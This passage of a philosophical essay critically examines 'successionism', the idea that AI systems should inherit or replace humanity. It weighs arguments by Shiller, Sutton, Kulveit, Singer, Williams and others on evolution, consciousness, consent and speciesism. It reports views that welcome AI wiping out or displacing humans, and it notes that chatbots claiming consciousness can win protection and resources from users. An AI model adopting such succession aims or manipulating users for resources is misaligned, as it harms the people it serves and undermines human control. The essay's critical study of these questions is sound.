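Verdon, in his physics, and Sutton, in his four stages, both move from how the universe develops to how people should feel about it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. In a related criticism, G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that Herbert Spencer had confused "more evolved" with "better". Moore reasoned that someone can agree that a thing is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is better, so the two expressions can't mean the same thing.

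T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", not by imitating it. He reasoned that evolution produced murderers as well as philanthropists, so both follow nature. The fittest are only the fittest for their conditions, and if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, they might be lichens and microscopic algae. Fifty years later, in the same Oxford lecture series, his grandson Julian Huxley argued instead that evolution has a direction that can guide ethics.

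Moore's conclusion doesn't follow, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, but producing entropy is a poor candidate. A forest fire turns useful energy into waste heat far faster than the living forest did, and few people would think that a reason to start one. Verdon could answer that a fire soon burns out, while a growing civilisation dissipates more energy in the long run, but that wouldn't explain why dissipating energy is worth wanting.

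None of this counts against Shiller, because he states a moral premise openly and doesn't derive it from evolution. Vox objects that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point and that value is always value to someone. Shiller can agree, since things would have value to his artificial beings. Huxley's argument also rules out a common defence of humanity, because if evolution can't show that machines ought to replace us, it can't show that we ought to stay either. Shiller similarly says that treating our naturalness as a chief virtue is ad hoc.

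### Successors with no inner life

If the machines that succeeded us felt nothing, Faggella's flame would go out, however much they built. The astronomer Martin Rees says his support for succession depends on whether the machines are conscious, in Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible but defends this only briefly. We think other animals have experiences because they behave as we do and similar processes in their heads produce the behaviour. He suggests that the same reasoning could apply to artificial minds. This is reasonable for a machine that works like a brain, but a language model talks about feelings because it learned from people who had them. As section 3 explained, two systems can produce the same output by different steps, so what today's models say about feelings doesn't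 show that processes like ours produce it. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to hold that artificial minds are impossible or that we could never know whether we had made one.

Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious doesn't by itself rule out replacement. Suppose a human future is worth 10, a future of conscious machines is worth 100, and a future of unconscious machines is worth nothing. If there is a 20% chance that the machines are conscious, replacing people now is worth 20 on average, twice as much as staying. But if people first spent a century finding out, they could hand over only if the machines were conscious, which is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 on average. Waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than about 29% of that value, and a century is only 0.01% of a future that lasts a million years. The argument for waiting fails if research can never settle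 the question, because people would then have to choose between keeping humans, who they know are conscious, and handing over to machines that might not be.

Another reply is that consciousness is the wrong test. *On the moral patiency of non-sentient beings (Part 1)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that having goals and making choices matters more, and that respecting agents without feelings helps avoid conflict and makes cooperation possible. These are good reasons to keep agreements with such agents, as people keep contracts with companies, but not to prefer a world that contains only such agents.

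Conscious successors might also care about very little. In Bostrom's scenario in section 8, minds that only work crowd out those that enjoy music or friendship. Kulveit adds that people may be unable to state much of what they value, so they could destroy it without noticing.

Forethought, a research organisation, responds to this worry in a 2026 case for handing high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality. It says that a future under human control would probably also be far from ideal, and that human values will change greatly with or without AI. It also suggests a deal in which present values govern the region of space around us, while the AI systems use distant regions to create as much value as possible. If such a deal is feasible, it undermines Shiller's case for extinction, which depends on people and machines competing for the same resources. But the weaker side would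 need a way to enforce the deal after giving up power.

### Nobody has asked

People now alive have plans, children and a legal right not to be killed, and very few of them have agreed to be succeeded by machines. Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

Shiller and Sutton both reject force. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this "a very important point". This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, that no government or organisation can steer events, because people who object to succession would then have no way to refuse it. Sutton also said that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or states. That is largely true, but it is a reason to give them more influence rather than take away what they have.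 Patel answered that discontented Russians in the early 1900s should still have asked what kind of change they were getting before they backed a revolution.

Elsewhere Sutton has sounded less concerned about consent. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that David A. Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on people Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics". In an extract given in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AI systems that decided to wipe out humanity, and Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". But murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whether or not human DNA is sacred.

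Successionists can answer that no generation consents to the world it inherits, and that the industrial revolution did a lot of good even though nobody voted on it. But people who disliked factories were able to pass laws about them, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to reverse the decision.

Consent also matters to Shiller's own principle, which applies only if we would lose comparatively little. Many people would regard the end of human children as a terrible loss. Shiller treats such attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own race. But the loss can hurt people even if their attachment is a bias, so he would have to show either that most people would come to accept extinction calmly or that their grief shouldn't count.

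### Is it speciesist to object?

In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that a being's pain matters equally whatever its species, just as a person's pain matters equally whatever their race.

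Singer's principle is not enough to support Page's argument. If an AI can suffer, the principle requires us to count its suffering, but it doesn't entitle the AI to replace us. A doctor who gives equal weight to all her patients' pain still may not let one of them die so that a happier person can have the bed. People can therefore oppose replacement without giving special weight to being human, as long as they hold that it is wrong to sacrifice existing beings for better-off ones. This objection doesn't apply to Shiller's gradual version of replacement, because it sacrifices nobody's life.

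The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that a person who sided with them would have misunderstood what morality is for, and that the proper question was "Which side are you on?" He denied that loyalty to humanity resembles racism, because racists have to invent reasons for ranking people by colour, whereas we all rely on the reason "it's a human being" every day.

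Nationalists have also asked which side people are on, and have done terrible things as a result. Loyalty is more defensible when it protects one's own group than when it licenses harm to others. A parent who feeds her own child first does nothing wrong, but it would be wrong for her to steal another child's food. If billions of AI systems turned out to be conscious and people kept them as property, "we are human" would be a very poor excuse. The charge of speciesism is therefore strongest in that case, which has little to do with extinction.

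### Why the idea spreads, and who makes the choice

Kulveit, who also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, asks why people adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly tries to reduce conflict between its expectations and what it observes, or among its beliefs. People who build AI face plenty of this conflict, because they know the arguments that AI could end in disaster, yet they are working to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and they grew up in a world where new technology mostly improved life.

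The story that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all this, because it makes the builders heroes and gives the future a happy ending. Kulveit thinks people assemble such stories from existing ideas, such as contempt for "dumb apes", the fight against prejudice, and the belief that history has a direction. AI systems may help to spread these stories. A chatbot character that claims to be conscious can win protection and resources from its users, though companies have an incentive to train their products to deny being conscious.

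This account fits the man at the New York symposium who told Vox's reporter that he would accept human extinction "on the cosmic level". The man, a researcher at a major AI company, reasoned that the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human text. But a comforting belief can be true, and opponents of succession can also cast themselves as heroes. Kulveit offers examples but no measurements. He expects the tension to be greatest among those closest to AI development, which a survey could test. If successionism were no more common among them than among people in other technical jobs, that would count against his theory.

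His more damaging objection is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the much stronger claim that the succession we are likely to get would be good. Shiller's paper supports only the modest claim, because it assumes that engineers can choose what the successors will be like, and we can't be sure of that if companies are racing to build them.

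Talk of cosmic stages and natural successors can also hide who is making the decisions. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who claim in an essay that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to begin it. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have chosen to hasten the revolution and stand to profit if it comes.

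The philosopher Émile Torres extends this criticism by distinguishing terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. Many people in AI who promise to protect "humanity" oppose only final extinction, so they could claim success if machines carried on after every human had died.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the wish for superior successors to twentieth-century eugenics. One link is Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Thelot places Moravec in a related tradition of people who dream of escaping the body through technology. These origins don't prove the idea false, and Shiller, unlike many eugenicists, would leave people free to have children. But Shiller adopts the ethicist Julian Savulescu's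 principle that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. Somebody has to decide which lives are best, and for AI a handful of companies would mostly make that decision.

### What makes someone a descendant?

Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Neither shared genes nor shared culture determines whether AI systems count as our offspring. An adopted child is fully her parents' child even though she shares none of their recent ancestry, and nobody considers a library a descendant even though it contains far more human culture than any child will ever learn.

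*Why I am not a successionist* compares machines succeeding humans to an imagined case in which chimpanzees kept llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and kind, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. The llamas would owe their existence to the chimpanzees and might be better in every way, but few people would describe this as chimpanzees evolving into something greater. The author would prefer our actual descendants to inherit the future, even if they spread more slowly and produced less total happiness.

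AI systems learn from human writing, whereas the llamas presumably didn't learn from chimpanzees, so AI systems have a better claim to be our heirs. But they would inherit much more from some people than from others. A language model resembles the whole body of text it learned from rather than any particular parent, and most of that text comes from people who wrote a lot in a few widely used languages. A grandmother who told her stories aloud in an unwritten language would have grandchildren who resemble her, but a language model would learn almost nothing from her.

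In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating such offspring could give our lives more meaning. He bases this partly on the "collective afterlife", the existence of lives like ours after we die. People plant oaks and study diseases they won't live to see cured partly because they expect somebody to benefit. Artificial offspring could keep that expectation alive if humanity were doomed anyway. If it isn't, they could live alongside human children, and Danaher's argument gives no reason to choose one over the other.

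Even a true descendant may not deserve power. Patel reminded Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would calmly hand the world to a future generation of them. Most parents would rather leave the family business to a decent stranger than to a cruel son, and would want to see how the stranger behaved before signing it over.
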